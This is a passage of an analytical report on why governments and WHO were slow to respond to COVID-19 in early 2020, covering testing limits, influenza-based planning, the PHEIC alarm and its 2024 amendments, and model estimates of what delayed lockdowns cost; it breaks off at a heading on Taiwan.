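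On 17 January, Health Protection Scotland's *HPS Briefing Note 2020/03* (2020) repeated the Chinese count of 41 cases. Imperial College London published a much higher estimate the same day, and an official who read both documents could no longer reasonably believe the count. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (2020) removed most of the remaining doubt. Using data up to 22 January, it found that the reported cases strongly indicated spread between people and increasingly pointed to self-sustaining spread. After that, "no evidence" was wrong, and the burden-of-proof error explains little about how governments treated the question of spread between people. The same error recurred over whether people without symptoms could infect others.

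### Looking only where the virus was expected

A health agency that tests only travellers will miss cases in everyone else. China was the first to make a version of this mistake. Its national case definition of mid-January required a link to Wuhan, a list of clinical signs and genetic sequencing. The authorities then loosened the definition several times. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated that if China had used its broadest definition from the start and had enough tests, it would have counted about 232,000 cases by 20 February, instead of the 55,500 or so it did count.

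The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at first recommended testing only people who had symptoms and had either travelled to the affected part of China or been close to a known patient. In February a hospital in northern California admitted a severely ill woman who had done neither. The hospital said she was not tested straight away because she did not meet the criteria. Her positive result came on 26 February, and the CDC widened the criteria the next day.

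In early February, CDC sent test kits to state laboratories, many of which found that the kits gave positive results on samples containing no virus. CDC later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. For most of the month, the states had to send their samples to CDC's laboratory in Atlanta. Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap with their own tests, but once the government declared a public health emergency on 31 January, they needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator. The FDA relaxed that requirement on 29 February.

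The Seattle Flu Study showed what wider testing would have found. Its researchers had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers to learn how influenza moves through a city. Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor who helped lead the study, asked state and federal officials for permission to test the swabs for the new virus. They refused because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had agreed to research on influenza, so their consent did not clearly cover diagnosing another disease. The team began testing anyway on 25 February. Within days it found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled and told the health authorities, and regulators soon ordered it to stop testing.

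The teenager lived in the same county as the first known American patient, whose infection CDC had announced on 21 January, and the two viruses were genetically similar. Trevor Bedford, a biologist on the study, concluded that the virus had been spreading there unnoticed for about six weeks. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) later found it more likely that a second traveller had brought the virus to the area in February. The unauthorised test had correctly revealed local spread, but the six-week estimate was probably too high.

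Strict testing rules are reasonable when a disease is rare, but officials could not reasonably treat the results as evidence about people outside the groups tested. If a laboratory tests 10,000 people, 5 of whom are infected, with a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 1 healthy person in 200, it will find at most 5 real cases and about 50 false ones. For the same reason, it makes sense to test travellers first and to use a limited supply of tests on the people most likely to be infected. A US Senate committee, quoted by Erik Dahl in Just Security, found that CDC missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February, and that this led to false assurances that the virus was not spreading there. CDC knew by the second week of February that its kits were failing, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

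Britain had a working test early but could not run many tests. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists limited testing and inadequate surveillance among the reasons ministers failed to see how far the virus had spread.

### Planning for influenza, remembering SARS

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". UK planners had concentrated on influenza for years. They assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading through the country, so their strategy dealt mainly with treating the sick and coping with deaths. It included little about large-scale contact tracing or closing down public life.

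Planners had reason to focus on influenza. It had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, whereas SARS had died out and MERS had never spread widely. But in 2016 British officials rehearsed for outbreaks of both MERS, in Exercise Alice, and influenza, in Exercise Cygnus. Nikki Ikani, who studies warning failures at Leiden University and King's College London, says in *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19* (Joi, 2026) that the reports on both exercises criticised the reliance on outdated influenza plans. She attributes the failure to "misplaced confidence in the wrong model". This confidence was widespread. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) found that countries' scores in international assessments of preparedness did not predict how well they contained the virus.

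Officials looked to SARS for guidance on symptoms. People with SARS rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, so isolating those with symptoms was enough to end the outbreak, as a book extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) recounts. Whether that would work again depended on how many people each patient infected while they had no symptoms. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 others on average. If 10% of those infections happen while the patient has no symptoms, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appear leaves 0.25 infections per patient, and the outbreak quickly dies out. If the share is 40%, 1 infection per patient remains and the outbreak doesn't shrink. Above 40%, it grows even though every patient with symptoms is isolated.

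The evidence on asymptomatic transmission changed from day to day. At a meeting on 27 January, Whitty could not guarantee that people without symptoms were not infectious, but said there was no evidence of it happening in Germany, according to The Independent. The next day he took the health secretary, Matt Hancock, aside and told him there was now "credible evidence" from Germany, The Herald reports. Also on 28 January, a Public Health England paper for the government's scientific committee, SAGE, *Are asymptomatic people with 2019nCoV infectious* (2020), discussed the same German case and advised that the data were "not adequate to provide evidence for major asymptomatic/subclinical transmission". In early February a journalist at *Science* reported that the Chinese visitor at the centre of the German cluster had had mild symptoms, which gave officials reasonable grounds to doubt the case.

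Hancock later told the inquiry that spread without symptoms should have been the baseline assumption. That is partly hindsight, because in January nobody knew how common it was. But the policy of isolating only people with symptoms depended on such spread being rare, and there was no basis for assuming that either. One scientist told The Independent's *Coronavirus* that he had warned Scottish health officials in early February that quarantining only travellers with symptoms was insufficient. By 20 February there was much better evidence. Of 634 people who had tested positive on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, 328 had no symptoms when tested. Some of them would develop symptoms later, and a positive test did not prove that they were infectious, but the results showed that a search for people with coughs and fevers could miss half of the infections.

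### Misjudging the speed

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed volunteers the first few values of a rapidly growing quantity and asked them to predict a later one. Often two thirds of the volunteers gave an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested Americans on the growth of coronavirus cases and found the same tendency. In their experiments, correcting people's misperception reduced the error and increased support for social distancing.

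The British government had professional modellers on SAGE, which first met on 22 January, according to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. They understood exponential growth but had the wrong numbers to put into the calculation. Some ministers may have ignored the pandemic because they couldn't picture a doubling curve, but the government did not have to rely on intuition.

In mid-March SAGE thought that British cases were doubling every five or six days. The real figure was probably between three and four days. Jefferson (2025), a critic of the inquiry's report, says in *Transmitting uncertainty* that the report gives the same early range. Over two weeks, an outbreak becomes about 6 times as large if it doubles every 5.5 days, and 16 times as large if it doubles every 3.5 days.

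A delay in detection makes this worse. If 10 days pass between infection and a confirmed test, today's count describes the epidemic of 10 days ago. If infections double every 3.5 days, there are now about seven times as many, even if laboratories detect every case, and British laboratories were missing most of them. *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, by Pym for the BBC, reports the inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March but that scientists did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. A day later it was clear that there were several times as many cases as they had thought.

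Their ignorance is a better excuse for the estimate than for the confidence placed in it. Everyone involved knew that Britain was testing few people, and by late February northern Italy had shown how quickly hospitals could fill after a country discovered its first local cases. The inquiry's report, as quoted in *9 Shocking Things We Learnt From The Official Report*, says Italy's crisis "should have prompted urgent planning across the four nations".

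### The memory of false alarms

In early 1976 an influenza virus resembling that of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. On the advice of David Sencer, the director of the CDC, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus never spread beyond the base, and Sencer lost his job.

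In 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic, but a milder one than governments had planned for. British officials published a worst-case estimate of 65,000 deaths in Britain, where 457 people died. Politicians in several countries accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to the benefit of vaccine manufacturers. An official British review found the response proportionate, but many people remembered it as an expensive overreaction.

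Some evidence suggests that such memories mattered in 2020. Dominic Cummings, who had been chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told members of parliament in 2021 that Johnson had regarded the virus as a scare story in February 2020 and called it the new swine flu. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by then, so his word alone is weak evidence. But Johnson had expressed a similar worry publicly in a speech on 3 February 2020, when he warned that new diseases could set off a panic that went "beyond what is medically rational" and did unnecessary economic damage. The evidence that memories of 1976 mattered is much weaker. Commentators often cite 1976 as a reason for American caution, but that is mostly inference, and the documented American failures had more immediate causes.

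Officials were right to worry about false alarms, since the 1976 swine flu vaccine injured people who had been in no danger. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US government by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, criticised US officials for combining the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. They could have produced and stored it while they waited to see whether the virus spread. In February 2020, governments could likewise have bought tests and protective equipment and drafted rules for closing schools without closing any. A false alarm would then have wasted some money and a few weeks of officials' time. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* found that none of the UK's four governments had drawn up plans for a lockdown before they needed one.

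### Vague warnings and inattentive leaders

Erik Dahl blames both the intelligence agencies and the leaders they served for the failure. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, warned Congress about the risk of a pandemic, but the same assessment also covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and environmental change, and gave no reason to put disease first. Once the outbreak began, Dahl writes in Just Security, the agencies did little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading. On 23 January 2020 President Donald Trump's briefers told him that the virus "did not appear that deadly".

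That briefing was more defensible than it looks. *Real-time tentative assessment* put the risk of death among hospital patients at 14%, with a range of 3.9% to 32%, but noted that the overall picture might change as doctors identified more mild cases. The new disease did turn out to kill a smaller share of its patients than SARS. But it was a mistake to take that as good news, because SARS killed few people as a result of infecting few. A virus that infected 80% of the UK's 67 million people and killed 1 in 100 of those infected would kill more than 500,000.

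Hallett found that all four British governments knew at the time that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the reasonable worst case. This is the main problem with applying Dahl's argument about vague warnings to Britain. The argument fits 2019 and perhaps early January 2020, but by February ministers had a specific warning about a specific virus, including an estimate of how many people it could infect.

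Officials were also busy with other matters. Lee Cain, Boris Johnson's director of communications, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the virus was a "low priority" in Downing Street in early January 2020, when Brexit, a cabinet reshuffle and a high-speed railway also needed attention. That ranking was reasonable when there were only a few dozen known cases, all in one Chinese city, but what happened in February is much harder to defend. openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break* reports that Johnson received no updates on the virus from his staff between 14 and 24 February, even though the government's emergency committee met twice in that period. His former private secretary told the inquiry that he could not recall why.

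The best defence of Johnson's office is that the health department had reassured it. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that Hancock gave Downing Street and the Cabinet Office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that Chris Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, failed to correct it. A prime minister who believes that a capable department has a plan may sensibly leave it to do the work. Ikani describes how warnings lose urgency as they pass up through a bureaucracy, but this reassurance reached the top without being weakened.

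Hallett accepts that ministers worked under extreme pressure, at first without good data, and often had no good options, but she still calls February 2020 "a lost month". Her judgment holds up better than most criticism made in hindsight because it relies on what the governments already knew, which was that the virus had left China, that China had undercounted its cases, and that the worst case was catastrophic. These facts did not prove in early February that Britain would need a lockdown, but they were ample reason to ask the health department to show its plan, and asking would have revealed that the plan was for influenza.

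## Why did the international alarm come late and change so little?

WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 and declared a PHEIC, its formal international alarm, 30 days later. Most governments did little for another 41 days, until WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020.

### How the alarm works

The procedure starts with the government of the affected country. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations contains a flowchart, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, with four questions:

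- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to any two, they must notify WHO. If not, they reassess when they learn more. They must notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers.

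The Wuhan pneumonia met this test by 31 December. Its cause was unknown, which made it unusual, and seven of the 27 known patients were seriously ill. Officials could answer yes to two of the test's questions without knowing whether the disease spread between people. Yet *COVID-19*, the main report of the international review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, lists three ways WHO heard of the outbreak on 31 December, and none was a notification from China's government. Taiwan's disease-control agency emailed WHO, WHO's scanner picked up the ProMED post, and WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan health commission's public bulletin. WHO formally asked China to verify the reports on 3 January, and Chinese officials described 44 cases the same day.

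Governments have 24 hours to notify WHO, but WHO's *IHR Brief 2* explains that this period begins only once officials have assessed the event. They have 48 hours to do that after an urgent report reaches the national level. A country could therefore follow the rules and still take three days to notify WHO after its national government receives the report. The rules also require local officials to report upwards immediately, which officials in Wuhan had failed to do.

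The director-general makes the final decision on whether to declare a PHEIC, after consulting the affected government and an emergency committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. After declaring a PHEIC, he issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice.

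### The January meetings

The committee first met on 22 January, by teleconference. Its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, and they advised that it was not. After Wuhan announced new containment measures, Tedros asked them to meet again on 23 January.

The case for declaring an emergency was already strong. According to the committee's statement, published by WHO (2020), China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths (3%, though the statement gives 4%). A quarter of the confirmed cases were severe. The virus had passed from person to person several times in succession in Wuhan, and there were clusters outside the province. By a preliminary estimate, each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, enough for the outbreak to keep growing. Japan, Thailand and South Korea had also found cases.

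The statement only outlines the opposing case because members have a duty of confidentiality. Several members thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. The committee also noted that the source of the virus and the extent of its spread between people were still unclear. These unknowns made it hard to tell how bad the outbreak would become, but the definition of a PHEIC doesn't require certainty about that. The committee advised WHO to send an international mission and every country to prepare to find and isolate cases. An outbreak that justified this advice seems, at least potentially, to have required a coordinated international response.

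Tedros followed the committee. He told reporters that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

By the next meeting, on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, about 14 times as many as a week earlier, although some of the increase probably came from more testing. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) counted 83 cases in 18 other countries, while the Independent Panel gives 98. Only seven of the 83 patients had not been to China, but the virus had spread from person to person in three countries outside China. The committee now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one.

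He presented the decision as a response to the risks beyond China's borders, not as a judgment on China (Ravelo, 2020, *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*). The committee likewise asked people to see it "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". They probably said this because governments treated a declaration as a mark against the affected country. That gives the country a reason to resist a declaration and may make experts hesitate to recommend one.

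The committee also advised against any restriction on travel or trade. A government that turned travellers away, or delayed them by more than 24 hours, had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Such rules have a sensible purpose, since countries that expect to lose trade when they report an outbreak have a reason to hide it. But the most specific instruction accompanying the alarm was therefore about what governments should not do.

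### Would eight more days have helped?

The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. The panel refers to the four questions of Annex 2, which determine only whether a government must notify WHO, but its conclusion also holds under the definition of a PHEIC, for the reasons above. The panel acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight, but this conclusion depends little on it, because the committee had most of the relevant evidence at the time.

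The panel thinks WHO should also have told countries to assume that the new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless evidence specifically indicated otherwise. That would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to wait. More generally, the panel contrasts disease scanners, which share rumours within hours, with the IHR, under which officials verify reports, protect confidentiality and wait for an event to meet a threshold. It found that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

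A declaration on 22 January, eight days earlier, would probably have meant only eight more days of waiting for most governments. The panel calls February 2020 a "lost month" for the world, as Hallett later did for Britain. It says this happened because governments didn't sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Only a minority responded comprehensively, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case.

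### Why the declaration moved so few governments

The declaration hardly changed WHO's practical advice. On 23 January, before WHO declared a PHEIC, the committee told all countries to prepare for containment through "active surveillance, early detection, isolation and case management, contact tracing" and the prevention of further spread. On 30 January it repeated that passage word for word. It added that countries could still interrupt the spread if they took strong measures, including social distancing "commensurate with the risk", but it left each government to work out what that meant.

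No government had to do anything on the list. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* points out that WHO has no authority to compel countries to act, and that enforcement depends on political will. Under the IHR, a declaration also gave finance ministries no new funds and required no payment from them.

WHO used the same alarm for very different dangers. Two other PHEICs were in force on 30 January 2020, one for polio since 2014 and one for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since July 2019. Neither required rich countries to do much at home. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the new declaration was to alert countries with weak public health systems. British and American officials could easily have concluded that the warning was mainly for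 other countries, and some already remembered the 2009 alarm as an overreaction.

According to the Independent Panel, many people had not understood that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue, and calls were growing for WHO to use the more familiar word "pandemic". Tedros used it on 11 March. The IHR did not define the word at the time, and his use of it created no legal duty, but many governments acted soon afterwards.

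The evidence that governments would have acted six weeks sooner if WHO had used the word "pandemic" on 30 January instead of 11 March is weak. By 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. Many governments had outbreaks of their own or had watched hospitals fill elsewhere, and they would have had strong reasons to act whatever WHO called the disease. The word may have helped some leaders justify decisions they were already close to making. If Tedros had said "pandemic" on 30 January, with 83 known cases outside China, many would probably have accused him of exaggerating.

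### A new level above the old one

WHO's member states amended the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They created a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, a PHEIC must involve a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

- it has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
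- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency when the risk is high, without waiting for hospitals to fill. In 2020 this might have allowed Tedros to issue a formal version of his 11 March warning some weeks earlier. It would not have brought the first alarm forward, because a committee that couldn't agree on a PHEIC on 22 January would not have agreed on something more serious. That committee wanted a lower level of alert. Member states considered an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC, but rejected it. The recommendations that accompany a pandemic emergency are also still not binding.

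The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, explains that amendments to the IHR bind every member state that doesn't reject them by a deadline. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they first needed parliamentary approval. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have had political objections. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using an alarm level that these eleven states have not accepted.

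The United States rejected the amendments in 2025 (Aboulenein, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, Reuters, 2025). The US health department objected that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). The amendments don't give WHO that power, since the amended text still defines its recommendations as non-binding. By then, the United States had begun a 12-month withdrawal from WHO, of which it was by far the largest funder, and had left negotiations on a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement.

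The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The treaty has no alarm of its own and relies on declarations under the IHR. It would give those declarations at least one concrete consequence, since participating manufacturers would aim to allocate 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests to WHO during a pandemic. This would help poorer countries once those products existed, but would do little about a government that waits through the first month.

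The agreement is not yet in force. Countries must ratify it first, and they cannot begin until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, reports that governments aimed to have the annex ready for the May 2027 assembly. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that a Brazilian ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access to pathogens and benefit sharing.

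### A quicker declaration in 2026

Tedros acted much faster in the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026. He declared a PHEIC on 17 May, about two days after laboratories identified the virus. He had consulted the health ministers of both affected countries. On 20 May he said that no director-general had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it.

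WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed 246 suspected cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with only eight confirmed there and two in Uganda. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and clusters of deaths had appeared across a whole province. Tedros concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger than the count. He treated limited testing as a reason for concern, whereas many officials in January 2020 had taken comfort from a low count. The amendments don't fully explain his speed, since the earlier rules also left the final decision to the director-general.

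The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 24 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The virus had already been spreading for about two months, there was no approved vaccine, and fighting obstructed health workers. Even so, Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) judged the early response prompt. The case is good evidence that WHO can shorten the time between verification and alarm.

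### Would a graded alarm work better?

Volcano observatories usually have several alert levels. The US Geological Survey has four: normal, advisory, watch and warning. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists used a five-level scale on which level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks and level 4 within 24 hours. They raised the alert from level 3 on 5 June to level 5 on 9 June, and the authorities evacuated a widening area before the main eruption on 15 June.

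A similar scale for disease would let officials take modest precautions while the evidence was still weak. The emergency committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert on both 23 and 30 January 2020. *To tier or not to tier* traces the idea to a 2015 panel on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but sides with its critics and argues that COVID-19 exposed the limitations of an intermediate alert. The events of that January are the best evidence for this view. On 23 January WHO told every country to prepare for containment, which amounted to an intermediate alert. Most governments then failed to respond forcefully even to the full alarm a week later, so a lower alert seems unlikely to have persuaded them to act.

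A middle level can also make people too comfortable. In November 2019 New Zealand's volcano monitors raised the alert for Whakaari, an island volcano popular with tourists, from level 1 to level 2 on a scale that runs to 5. Tours continued, and three weeks later the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island, 22 of whom died. A divided committee might also settle on the middle level and stay there too long.

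Adding a higher level of alarm may weaken the one below it. In May 2026 the news site Health Policy Watch introduced its report on the Ebola emergency by saying that the outbreak "does not pose a pandemic threat". That was accurate, but WHO had no higher category to rule out before the amendments.

Alert levels could also go out of date quickly. If WHO had levels for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases, and cases doubled every three days, the outbreak would move up a level about every ten days. On 23 January the committee offered to meet again in about ten days, so at that pace each new level could be out of date by the next meeting. Volcanoes can change even faster, but an observatory monitors its instruments continuously and usually advises one national government, whereas WHO has to persuade nearly 200.

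The case for graded alerts is stronger if each level releases something useful. *From PHEIC to PHECs* proposes such a system for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, which can declare its own continental emergencies. Lower-level alerts would release some money, technical help and supplies before a full declaration. If WHO had had a level like this on 22 January 2020, the committee members who thought a PHEIC premature could have voted to send test supplies and money to the countries receiving the most travellers from Wuhan. The paper also shows why one global alarm may not suit every region, since WHO ended its PHEIC for mpox in September 2025 while cases were still surging in Ghana, Kenya and several other African countries.

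## What did delay cost, and what did the places that acted early do differently?

If infections double every 3.5 days, roughly as they did in Britain in mid-March 2020, waiting two weeks means four doublings, or 16 times as many infections when measures begin. In general, a delay of D days multiplies the number of infections by 2^(D/T), where T is the doubling time in days. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, explains that if growth is steady at first and the whole response comes one doubling time later, total infections, hospital admissions and deaths all double.

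Delay also prolongs the restrictions. Suppose a lockdown makes infections halve every 10 days. If a two-week delay allows four extra doublings, undoing them takes four halvings, or 40 more days of lockdown. Milder methods, such as contact tracing, may also stop working. If each patient has 10 close contacts, health workers have to trace 10,000 people when there are 1,000 patients, but 160,000 when there are 16,000.

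The formula assumes that nothing else slows the outbreak during the delay. If frightened people start staying at home before the government tells them to, the delay does less harm. Much of the argument about how much harm delay did in 2020 is about the extent to which people did this.

### Changing the dates in a model

Researchers estimate the harm from delay by building a model that reproduces the real epidemic, then rerunning it with a different start date for measures.

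Lai and colleagues used mobile phone data to simulate how people moved within and between cities in China, and reduced the simulated contacts in line with the real restrictions. Starting a week later would have tripled the number of new infections, according to Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*. If each week earlier would have cut cases to a third, starting one, two or three weeks earlier would have prevented about 67%, 89% or 96% of them. Finding and isolating patients made the most difference, and banning travel between cities made the least, because the virus had already left Hubei. The model assumed that patients infected nobody once doctors had found them, which may exaggerate the benefit of isolation, according to the review. The model also implied that China had found more than half of all infections, which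 was probably far too optimistic.

A team at Columbia University estimated how fast the virus spread in 3,142 US counties on each day from 15 March 2020, then simulated the same sequence of daily rates starting earlier. In the model, starting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May, or about 35,000. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%, or about 58,000. A week made much more difference where the outbreak was more advanced, and would have prevented 86% of deaths in the New York area. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* points out that the model combines all the measures, so a governor can't use it to decide which one to bring forward, and that the results apply mainly to dense cities.

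The best-known figure for England comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which fitted a model to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies. The model estimated 48,600 deaths by 1 July 2020. It gave 25,600 deaths (range 15,900 to 38,400) if lockdown had started one week earlier, and 132,800 if it had started one week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry subtracted 25,600 from 48,600 and reported that an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths. Given the model's range, the reduction could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

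In other models, too, acting days earlier or later changed the number of cases substantially. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites one by Yang and colleagues in which China would have had about 41,000 cases by the end of April if measures had begun five days earlier, and 352,000 if they had begun five days later. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, bringing England's measures forward by one week prevents 74% of confirmed cases, and by two weeks 93%. Those figures are close to the 75% and 94% that two and four fewer doublings would prevent, so that model adds almost nothing to the formula at the start of this section. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks because they are all based on the assumption that people would have responded to earlier measures much as they responded to the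 real ones.

### Were people already staying at home?

By 9 March 2020, only four days had passed since England recorded its first COVID-19 death. People might have been less willing to stay at home then than they were two weeks later, after seeing the news from Italy get worse and deaths rise in their own country. The Columbia team acknowledged this problem. If compliance would have been lower, the models' estimates of what an earlier start could have achieved are too high.

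The same reasoning applies even more strongly to estimates of deaths under a later lockdown. The figure of 132,800 deaths depends on people continuing to mix for another week while hospitals filled. The experience of Sweden, which never ordered its population to stay at home, suggests that people would not have kept mixing as before. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Imperial College model predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave under social distancing without a full lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. Sweden's death rate was still several times that of neighbouring Norway, so its experience is poor evidence that restrictions made no difference.

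Wood and colleagues also argue that infections in England were already falling when the lockdown began. Deaths lag infections by about three to four weeks on average, but the lag varies between patients, so they worked out which pattern of daily infections best explained the later deaths. In most of the ten countries they examined, infections peaked before a full lockdown or fell without one. A separate survey in England asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started. The reported dates also put the peak before the lockdown, though people misremember dates and some had probably had another illness.

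Knock and colleagues found that infections were rising until the eve of the lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute this finding to the model's rigid assumption that the rate of contact could change direction only at 12 chosen dates. The model therefore could not reproduce a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery. When two of Wood's team rebuilt it with more flexibility and changed some of its other inputs, the estimated peak in infections came earlier. The original model also left out infections caught in hospital, although it included care homes.

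If Wood and colleagues are right, the voluntary measures of 16 March and people's own caution were mostly responsible for ending the epidemic's growth. That is a strong objection to the claim that only a compulsory lockdown could have worked, but a much weaker one to the claim that delay did harm, because the voluntary measures could also have come earlier. The inquiry concluded that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

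The figure of 23,000 depends on moving both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, reported in a letter of February 2026 that Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed this. The calculation therefore compares what happened with a scenario in which the voluntary advice came on 9 March and the lockdown order on 16 March. The inquiry's summary had presented the figure as the effect of ordering a lockdown on 16 March, but that change alone would probably have saved fewer people. The regulator also objected to the statement that modelling had "established" the number. Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive, but he stood by the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

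*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, shows that the benefit of an earlier lockdown depends heavily on what people are already doing. In most of its scenarios, locking down a week or two earlier substantially reduced hospital admissions. But starting the second lockdown a week earlier made no clear difference in either place, and people there had been reducing their contacts before it began.

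Some critics think timing hardly mattered, but two findings cited in UnHerd (2025) are weak evidence for this. One is a comparison of countries in which those that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. Such comparisons are seriously weakened by the fact that governments tend to impose restrictions sooner where the outbreak is worse. A country that locks down on 10 March with 10,000 infections has acted earlier by the calendar than one that locks down on 20 March with 100, but later in its epidemic. The other finding comes from a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. That figure is an average for lockdowns as a policy, so it doesn't measure the value of acting a week earlier during rapid growth.

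A better objection is that some of those saved in the spring might have died in the next wave. Knock and colleagues accept that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim the UK's total death toll of 227,000 would have been lower. Even so, postponing an infection made it less likely to be fatal. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during England's first wave, as doctors learned to treat the disease and hospitals came under less strain. Anyone who avoided infection until 2021 might also have been vaccinated by then.

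Restrictions were also expensive. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures cost £1 trillion or more and could have saved at most about 3 million years of life. That is over £300,000 per year of life, compared with the £30,000 that the health service normally accepts for a new medicine. But some of the economic damage would have happened anyway as people chose to stay at home, and the estimate covers the whole response, including months of later restrictions. The expense is a reason to prefer short measures, which are easiest to use while an outbreak is small.

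### Taiwan's first three weeks

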